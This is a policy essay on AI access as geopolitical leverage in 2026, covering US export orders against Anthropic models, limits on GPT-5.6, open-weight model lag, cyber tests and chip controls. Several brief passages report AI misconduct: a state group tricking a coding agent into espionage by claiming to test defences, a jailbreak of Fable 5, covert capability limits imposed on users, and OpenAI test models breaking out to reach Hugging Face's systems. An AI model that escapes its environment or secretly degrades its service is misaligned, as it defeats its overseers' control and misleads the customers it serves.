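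Other accounts differ. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that a security researcher who had seen the work denied it was a jailbreak and called it defensive research. According to another report, officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it by distillation, or training another model on its outputs. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

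Officials had reason to worry about misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. The group had told the model that it was testing defences, and the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The German broadcaster DW reported that American officials worried that foreign armed forces and intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, might use such abilities.

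Hoefer argues that the dispute is about what a government should have to show before it restricts a model. The test could be whether the model lets an adversary do something new, or only whether it has a dangerous ability, even if others have it too. Anthropic's defence relies on the first test. Its results are good evidence that this demonstration gave attackers little new help, but they do not settle whether another method could have got more out of Fable 5. The best argument for acting early is that a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread.

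### The limits on GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the Anthropic order, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI launched the model on 26 June to about 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected that it might need to release the model in stages, but not that the government would approve each customer.

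These limits did not come from a licence requirement. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making the process permanent, saying it kept the best tools from developers, security teams and foreign partners. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model, and OpenAI announced on 7 July that everyone would have access on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that companies need no permission and decide when to release their models.

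The government had just forced OpenAI's main competitor to withdraw two products, so it is hard to know how free OpenAI's choice was. The episode still suggests that a government on good terms with its AI companies may not need a legal order to decide who gets a new model first.

### From controlling chips to controlling use

American export rules mostly cover transfers of things such as machines, files and technical drawings. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export". From October 2022 the government used these rules to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department extended them to model weights through its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion.

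The framework divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies received preferential access to American chips, countries under a US arms embargo faced an almost total ban, and the rest faced caps on the computing power they could import. Some allies in the middle tier objected.

The framework required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world, and by default officials would refuse one for countries outside a favoured list. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the department set the threshold for "advanced" at 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, used in training. A data centre performing 10^19 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach it. The department believed that no existing model qualified, but expected the best ones to do so soon. It also claimed authority over weights that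 foreign companies trained abroad, if they used chips or servers subject to American rules.

The department exempted any model whose developer had published its weights. It also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than the largest published model, since controlling them would achieve little when people could download an equivalent. The control would therefore have covered fewer models each time someone published a larger one.

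The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. But the Commerce Department did not formally rescind it until 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). So the control on weights was still formally in place in June 2026, though the government was not enforcing it and did not rely on it against Anthropic.

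The threshold would also have missed many capable models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. Those models may or may not include Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Better algorithms let developers get more from the same computing power, so a fixed threshold misses more capable models over time. McCandlish said Anthropic has recommended since June that regulation of large developers' models start at 10^25 operations instead.

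The June letter avoided the problem by naming the two models. It also went further than the framework by controlling the use of a model whose weights never left Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department relied on two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

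The letter also conflicted with the department's earlier advice. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if they received no technology or source code. Hoefer points out that when a model answers a question, it isn't obvious whether the exported item would be the weights, the calculation or the ability itself. Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters thought existing law did not. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Anthropic obeyed at once, so the government had control in practice, but another company might fight a similar order in court.

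### What the order achieved

The June order showed that the American government can withhold a hosted model, which is the first condition for leverage. It is weaker evidence for the second condition, that customers would suffer badly without the model, because the models had been out for only three days and customers could still use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some businesses had already built the new models into their work and had to stop mid-task, usually with no contractual claim against Anthropic, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. A ban on every leading American model would do far more harm, but no government has tried one.

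Although the order was aimed at foreigners, American customers lost access too. A long ban would also have kept many engineers from working on their own company's best models, because much of the American industry's workforce comes from abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American laboratories as high as 70%, although some of those people will have become citizens.

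But much of this harm arose because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. If AI companies start checking nationality, as Greenberg Traurig advised them to consider, a government could cut off one country while other customers keep their access. Carrying out such a threat would do less harm to the government's own country, so other countries would have more reason to believe it.

The episode is the clearest case so far of a government using access to an AI model as pressure, but Washington put that pressure on an American company and made no reported demand of any foreign government. Officials lifted the restrictions once the company had promised to take several security measures, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had built a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than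 99% of cases. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most powerful models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so the order was not the only cause.

### How other countries reacted

Allies had no warning, and the first letter made no exception for them. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said publicly that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. He was objecting more to the unreliability than to the loss of the two models, so their quick restoration did little to address his complaint. A government choosing software for its hospitals or tax office has to plan many years ahead, and it now knows that Washington can withdraw an American model in an evening without publishing its reasons.

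Competitors saw the shutdown as an opportunity. The next day, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government followed a day later with a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its own new model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to the order. But training a leading model takes longer than a day or two, so the order can only have affected when the first two were released and how they were advertised. A better test of the order's effect is whether customers switched to competitors and did not return after 1 July.

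### The rules since June

The United States still has no settled public rule for when it will cut foreigners off from a model. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, told agencies to set up a voluntary system for companies to give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful new models, as Fortune (2026) reported. The White House says the same order rules out compulsory licensing of AI releases. The letter to Anthropic required a licence for exports, which is legally different from a licence to release a model, but it still took the models off the market. Anthropic has said it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models under published rules that apply equally to every developer.

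In November 2026, the Commerce Department rewrote its AI export rules, removing the 2025 control on model weights and focusing on who uses advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply those chips to any data centre in the world that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. That amount is less than half of what the 2025 framework would have let companies export without a licence as a small order. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department's authority for parts of these rules is again unclear, because the department had advised that renting out computing power was not an export and Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act.

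The new rule also affects models indirectly. It covers data centres whose non-Chinese customers train AI models for Chinese companies or supply models to them. An AI developer that rents computing power abroad could therefore put its host's chip supply at risk by selling to Chinese companies. The rule does not affect customers in allied countries, so another sudden cut-off like the one in June would probably again be a letter to one company.

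### Limits that companies set themselves

Companies also restrict access without any government order. Anthropic had decided to keep Mythos 5 from the public before the Commerce Department intervened. On Fable 5, automated filters block cybersecurity requests they flag as dangerous and send them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the filters strictly enough to block many harmless requests too, and the filter it added in June made such blocks more common in routine programming. OpenAI gives some customers more access than others and reviews accounts that show signs of misuse.

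A developer can therefore give a customer a worse service without cutting it off, and the customer may not know. The day after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reversed hidden limits on what the model could do, after AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Users noticed those limits within a day, but a foreign government would find it hard to prove that a model was performing slightly worse for its ministries than for other customers. A developer caught doing this, however, would lose customers far beyond that country.

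Hosting also lets a company see what its customers do. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and has promised to tell the US government about significant patterns it finds. The purpose is security, but the arrangement resembles Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. A foreign ministry therefore has another reason to prefer a model on its own machines, even if it trusts that nobody will cut off its access to a hosted one.

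So far both companies have pushed for wider access than the government wanted, since they earn money from foreign customers. They are therefore unlikely to cut off a whole country by choice, but they have little power to resist when their government insists.

### Could China do the same?

China's government has at least as much control over its AI companies as Washington has over American ones. Before offering a model to the public in China, a company must pass a security assessment and register the model with the internet regulator. More than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The state also holds shares with special rights in some leading AI firms. These rules govern services inside China and are not export controls, but a government with such powers could easily order a company to stop serving customers abroad.

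A Chinese order to cut off foreign customers would do less harm than an American one if the company had already published its model's weights. Customers could switch to another host running the same model, and might have to change little more than the address their software sends requests to. Beijing could do serious damage only to customers who relied on a Chinese model that nobody else could host, or on equipment and services tied to it.

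The Chinese government can still forbid the release of model weights that are not yet public. Moonshot, for example, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but scheduled the release of its full weights for 27 July. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think Beijing might restrict later models if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Countries that treat Chinese models as insurance against American pressure would then lose access to new ones.

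If China imposed such a ban, it would lose some of the goodwill and foreign customers that free models have brought it. The ban would also work slowly, because users abroad would keep every model they had already downloaded. The harm to them would depend on how soon those models became too old to be useful.

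## How much does it matter to be a few months behind?

A customer cut off from the best American models could switch to an open-weight one, so the harm depends on how much worse the replacement is. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses the term "frontier premium" for the practical advantage of the best AI systems over open-weight or other cheap alternatives. On most general tests, the best open-weight models are three or four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. Such a gap matters little for routine office work but a great deal for finding software flaws before an opponent does.

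### Why the premium limits what a leader can demand

For a country that could use an open-weight model instead, the yearly loss from a cut-off, and so the most it would concede to avoid one, is roughly

frontier premium − extra price of the best model

plus a one-off cost of switching.

In July 2026, the average task in a set of tests by the research firm Artificial Analysis cost $2.75 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $0.95 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model. The figures come from *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, an Economist article reprinted by Hindustan Times. A company running a million such tasks a year would pay $1.8 million more for Fable 5 than for Kimi K3. If Fable 5's better answers were worth an extra $2 million to the company, losing access would cost it only $200,000 a year, plus the trouble of switching. A government could not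 expect a concession worth more than that in return for restoring access.

This limit holds only while customers can get the alternative and run it. A leader might threaten to withhold chips as well as models, or try to suppress the alternative. Less than a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models or impose sanctions, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, an @IT report on work by the analyst firm RedMonk. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter opposing restrictions on open models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed it, including Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models. A ban inside the United States would still have left foreigners free to use the Chinese models.

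### Carnegie's four worlds

The three Carnegie Endowment researchers argue that a country's best strategy depends on how fast the best models improve and how large the frontier premium is, which gives four possible worlds. They define "Chokepoint World" as fast progress with a large premium. The positions of the other three in the arrangement below are inferred from their names.

| | Small premium | Large premium |
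|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. Huge amounts of computing power produce large gains, developers find ways to protect their methods, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The US government then has the means and the motive to keep the best models from foreigners. Leverage would be greatest in this world, because every month without access would leave a country further behind.

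If the premium were large and progress slow, the leader would also have something valuable to withhold. It could offer its best models to close allies, weaker versions to others and nothing to adversaries. But slow progress would give an excluded country more time to find a substitute, and the models it already had would stay useful for longer.

If progress were fast and the premium small, nearly every country could get powerful AI without the leader's permission. A country could still fall behind by reorganising its companies and public services too slowly, but it would not badly need any model that its rivals could withhold. Those rivals might still control the chips needed to run the models. If progress were slow and the premium small, models would be ordinary commodities, and threatening to stop selling them would have little effect.

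Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that speed and premium are linked, since progress that depends on enormous computing power may also favour whoever has the most of it. The world can also move from one box to another, and different industries could be in different boxes at once because the premium varies so much from task to task.

### Measuring the gap

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model 93 days behind closed models on 3 December 2026. That model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Raschka measured the lag from the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

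A lag calculated this way grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had risen to 93, although neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Fable 5.1 had changed.

The number of days also doesn't measure how far ahead the leader is now. On 3 December the best closed model was Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. If Anthropic had never released it, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been roughly level with the best closed model but would still have counted as 93 days behind by this method.

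*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that between January and May 2026, open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Those 8 points are about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, whose releases Epoch AI dates more than eight months apart. A four-month gap between open and closed models can therefore represent much more than four months of work for a single company.

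Faster progress also makes each month of delay more costly. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, compared the length of task, in human working time, that models complete half the time. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, it found that open models were 4.4 months behind and that closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model 4.4 months behind can handle tasks about 57% as long as the leader's. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would reduce this to 36%. (Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.)

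| What the researchers tested | Lag of the best open-weight models | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, Artificial Analysis index | 93 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability, Epoch AI index | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson |
| Length of task | 4.4 months | September 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |

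The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen. An average can also hide very uneven abilities. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, people comparing code for websites preferred Kimi K3's to every other model's, but it solved only about 39% of the problems on a very hard mathematics test where some American models scored close to 90%.

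These comparisons also hold only if the follower has enough hardware to run the models. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips as the hardware for serving Kimi K3. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on Artificial Analysis's main index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A country with few data centres and no foreign host it trusts is therefore further behind than these comparisons show.

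### When last year's model is enough

For much work, a better model adds little once an older one can do the job. A model that already sorts invoices correctly would not be much more useful for that task if it could also prove theorems. @IT reports that RedMonk used the leading closed models of November 2025 as one possible standard for "good enough" and judged that open-weight models had met it by April 2026, or July at the latest. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that customers will increasingly choose open models for repetitive automation.

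Use of open models has grown quickly. In May 2026, customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, used models from the top Chinese developers about as much as those from the top American developers. In June, their use of American models rose by two-thirds, while use of Chinese models tripled, according to Hindustan Times.

But OpenRouter's customers can easily switch between models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most. Closed models also took 96% of the money spent on models there between May and September 2025. Mozilla found that 73% of large companies had adopted closed models and 57% open ones, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Closed models still led in reasoning, finding information in very long documents, and complex, multi-step tasks. Some companies also pay a supplier to handle security and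 updates, which an open-weight model does not provide by itself.

A country that lost access to closed models would therefore lose tools its companies had chosen to pay for, but much of its routine work could continue. Threatening to withhold models would put more pressure on companies that rely on AI for difficult research or long engineering projects.

### When a small edge decides

A small lead matters much more when two sides compete for the same thing. For example, an attacker who finds a software flaw can use it to break in, unless the defender has already found and repaired it. An attacker's model may therefore be better than anything available a year ago and still fail because the defender's model is even better.

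The gap is also wider in cybersecurity than on general tests. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

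The most detailed official comparison is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which AISI and its American counterpart published in July 2026. In one test, they gave models 41 known flaws in software used by Google's Chrome browser and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which would let an attacker take over the target, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

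The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these figures overstate how well any of the models would do against a well-protected company.

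The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary foreign customers cannot do that, so they may gain much less from a closed model than the test scores suggest. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing broke out and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to use closed models in its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It used a Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai instead, according to @IT. The frontier premium in cybersecurity therefore goes mainly to those whom the developer, or its government, trusts with fuller access.

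That premium has already shrunk in places. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In Anthropic's tests, it built complete attacks on Chrome's software in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). GLM-5.3 had caught up on this test with a model from the spring, but the best closed models had improved since then.

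The July results show that open models still lagged far behind in the most dangerous abilities. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, was therefore premature in arguing in June that their progress had made it pointless to debate who should have access to Mythos. Anthropic also used the delay to give Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before comparable open models arrived about five months later, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping models closed, but a head start of that length is consistent with the independent measurements.

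A five-month lead helps only organisations that can fix their systems in that time. Woodward and Rogoyski note that attackers who use AI still mostly exploit familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software. A hospital that takes a year to install updates gains little from its government's early access to a better model.

A leader, though, can share early access selectively. Anthropic extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before Washington cut off all foreign access. An ally that depended on it to protect power stations or banks would have lost more than one that used AI to write reports.

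### The December 2026 cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly disclosed a discovery that gave the US government an advantage of this kind. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet by scrambling data so that only the intended recipient can read it. The companies told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to reveal and when. They are withholding their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public.

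The public learned of the problem on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the US government, urged operators of military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger encryption. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported that officials would not say which companies had found the weaknesses. The next day, the German cybersecurity agency told companies and public bodies to switch promptly, and an EU spokesman said Europe shared the American concerns. In Britain, the technical head of the National Cyber Security Centre said the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which suggests that British officials knew more than the public did.

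A government that learns of such a weakness first can protect its own systems before others know what to repair. If it also learns the method, it may be able to read other countries' messages. This advantage could outlast the lead in AI, because changing the encryption later does not protect messages already copied. There is no public evidence that the United States has used the findings in this way or asked any country for a concession in return for details.

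Its bargaining power is limited because the remedy is public. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers, and any country can adopt them without American permission. But switching takes time. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, while the EU's agreed deadline for its high-risk systems is the end of 2030, according to Bangla Mirror News' *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026). Countries that move slowly would be exposed for longer and have more reason to want the details.

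The secret may also be hard to keep. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, so a third might do the same. The NSA had asked both to confine such research to small teams working closely with the agency. The companies argued in a joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) inferred from this that the companies' tests were continuing. Foreign spies might also steal the findings. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that put both companies' security at or just below level three on RAND's five-level scale, which is too low to withstand espionage by a state.

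The models that found the weaknesses were not on the market, so they do not appear in any published comparison. Raschka's figure of 93 days is the gap between products that anyone can buy or download. The gap between what an American company can do privately and what its foreign rivals can do may be larger, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

### How distillation narrows the gap

A follower can catch up faster by learning from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records its answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can save much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. The developer still needs chips and a capable model of its own to train.

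In late July 2026, the White House threatened bans and sanctions while stepping up accusations that Chinese companies had improperly distilled other developers' models, as @IT reports. Developers who object to distillation cite their terms of service rather than copyright law, partly because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights.

Even if true, the accusations do not show how much of China's progress came from distillation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who is generally sceptical of claims that China has caught up, argued in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot had clearly distilled Anthropic's models but that this was "nothing close to the whole story". He thought Moonshot would have distilled them even if it helped only a little. Kimi K3 was the largest open model so far, which explained many of its gains, and its overall ability was about what the earlier trend in Chinese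 models predicted.

Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder suggested that it could help explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models at building cyberattacks. That is plausible because closed models refuse many such requests, leaving few answers to copy, but the test results alone cannot confirm it.

How much of China's progress comes from distillation matters because a leading developer can make distillation harder only by restricting access to its models. It can block suspicious accounts, show users less of a model's reasoning or keep its best models off the market, but each makes its products less useful to paying customers. If distillation explains most of China's progress, such restrictions could widen the gap within months and give Washington more to bargain with. If Chinese developers owe more to their own research and computing power,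 the restrictions would cost American companies sales and bring the US government little benefit.

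## Who controls the chips and minerals that AI needs?

Chinese developers can learn from American models, but they still need chips to train and run their own. The United States and its allies dominate chipmaking, while China dominates metal refining. Each country can therefore withhold supplies that the other cannot quickly replace, and both did so in 2025.

### How concentrated the supply chain is

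Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the stages of the AI supply chain on a single scale, using figures from July 2026. The scale is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. It squares each supplier's share of a market and adds up the results:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. American authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

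| Stage | Main supplier | Share | HHI | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | China | 99% | 9,804 | Less than for a mined metal, since alumina plants can recover it |
| Rare-earth processing | China | 90% | 8,100 | Four to five years to build a mine at a known deposit, and longer for a refinery |
| Most advanced lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | 10,000 | More than four years |
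| Most advanced fabrication | Taiwan | 92% | – | More than four years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | 100% together | 4,174 | More than four years |
| AI chips | Nvidia | 86% | – | More than four years |
| Cloud data centres | Three American companies | 63% together | 1,410 | About five years to connect a new power plant to the US grid |

The shares, index values and times for mines and power plants come from Akimitsu. "More than four years" is a minimum based on China's experience. The United States restricted China's supply of advanced chips in October 2022, and China still has no full substitute at any of those stages. The figure for Taiwan is based on a 2021 source and may be out of date.

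The market that regulators watch most closely, customers' use of AI models, is one of the least concentrated, with a score of only about 1,150. But the index depends on whether the researcher counts companies or countries. The production of frontier models scored about 490 in 2025 when counted by developer, but 5,539 in 2026 when counted by country, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. The country is usually the better unit for measuring leverage, since one government can order all its companies to stop selling.

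### Why a cheap metal can stop a factory

A chip contains so little gallium that its price barely affects the chip's cost. If gallium made up 0.1% of that cost, a tenfold rise in its price would add about 0.9%. But without gallium, the manufacturer could not make the chip. Akimitsu concludes that the danger with such minerals is losing the supply rather than paying higher prices.

China's control over these minerals comes more from its refineries than from its deposits. It has 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of the graphite, and it has barely 1% of the cobalt ore but refines 79% of the cobalt. Brazil has a quarter of the world's rare-earth reserves but mines almost none of them. Gallium is a by-product of making alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium.

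Other countries could build this capacity, and some used to have it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. A company thinking of building a refinery today must worry that Chinese producers will cut their prices until it fails. The US government has tried to remove that risk for one American producer, MP Materials. The Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million, guaranteed buyers for every magnet from the company's new plant, and set a minimum price for two of its metals for ten years, according to The Independent's *China's rare earth export delay offers US a chance*.

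### What the United States restricts

Nvidia responded to the October 2022 controls on chips and chipmaking machines by designing the H800, a chip for China that complied with them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek used H800s for V3 and R1, the models that made it well known. In October 2023 the Commerce Department changed its test from how fast chips exchange data to how much computing they do for their size. It also restricted more chipmaking machines and effectively extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to prevent resale, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

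The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened American export rules on AI chips. In May 2025 it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere might break American export law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Three months later it agreed to let Nvidia and its American competitor AMD sell some chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue.

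| What a Chinese company might want | American rule |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's newest chips, Blackwell and Rubin | No sales to China |
| Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips | Case-by-case licences, with conditions |
| Advanced chips for its own sites outside China | Licence, which officials normally refuse |
| Large amounts of rented computing power abroad | The data centre's chip supplier needs a licence |
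| Machines for making advanced chips | Licence |

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the H200 rule in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) bars a company from shipping to China more than half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the exporter must certify that its exports will not delay American buyers' orders.

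Despite Beijing's own limits on imports, Nvidia eventually sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. But about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but gave no reason.

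The rule on rented computing power came out the day before. It applies when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a small number for training a leading model. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

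### How many chips get through anyway

Smuggled chips made up an estimated third of China's computing power through 2025, but that figure is the midpoint of a wide range. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents, with a median of 660,000. Its figures imply a share of about a fifth to more than half. The lower end is fairly secure, because indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

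Trade records also suggest large leaks of chips to China. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The research group C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, but these were worth only about $13.4 million. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that smugglers had got computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and denied that Nvidia had broken the law.

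Chinese companies can also use banned chips without importing them. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the weights of Chinese models for signs of which chips were used. Developers fill a model with random numbers before training it, and the exact numbers depend partly on the chips that generate them. DePue's group recovered traces of these numbers and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Six models released by four Chinese companies since April 2026, including Kimi K3, matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026) points out that this does not prove smuggling. The companies may have rented the chips in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia could sell them legally.

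### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

Huang argued in December 2025 that the restrictions had not slowed China's progress, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025). Nvidia stood to gain from looser rules, but the small gap between Chinese and American models gives the argument some support. DePue's findings weaken it, because if Chinese developers trained their best models on Blackwells, the quality of those models is little evidence of how well China would do without banned American hardware.

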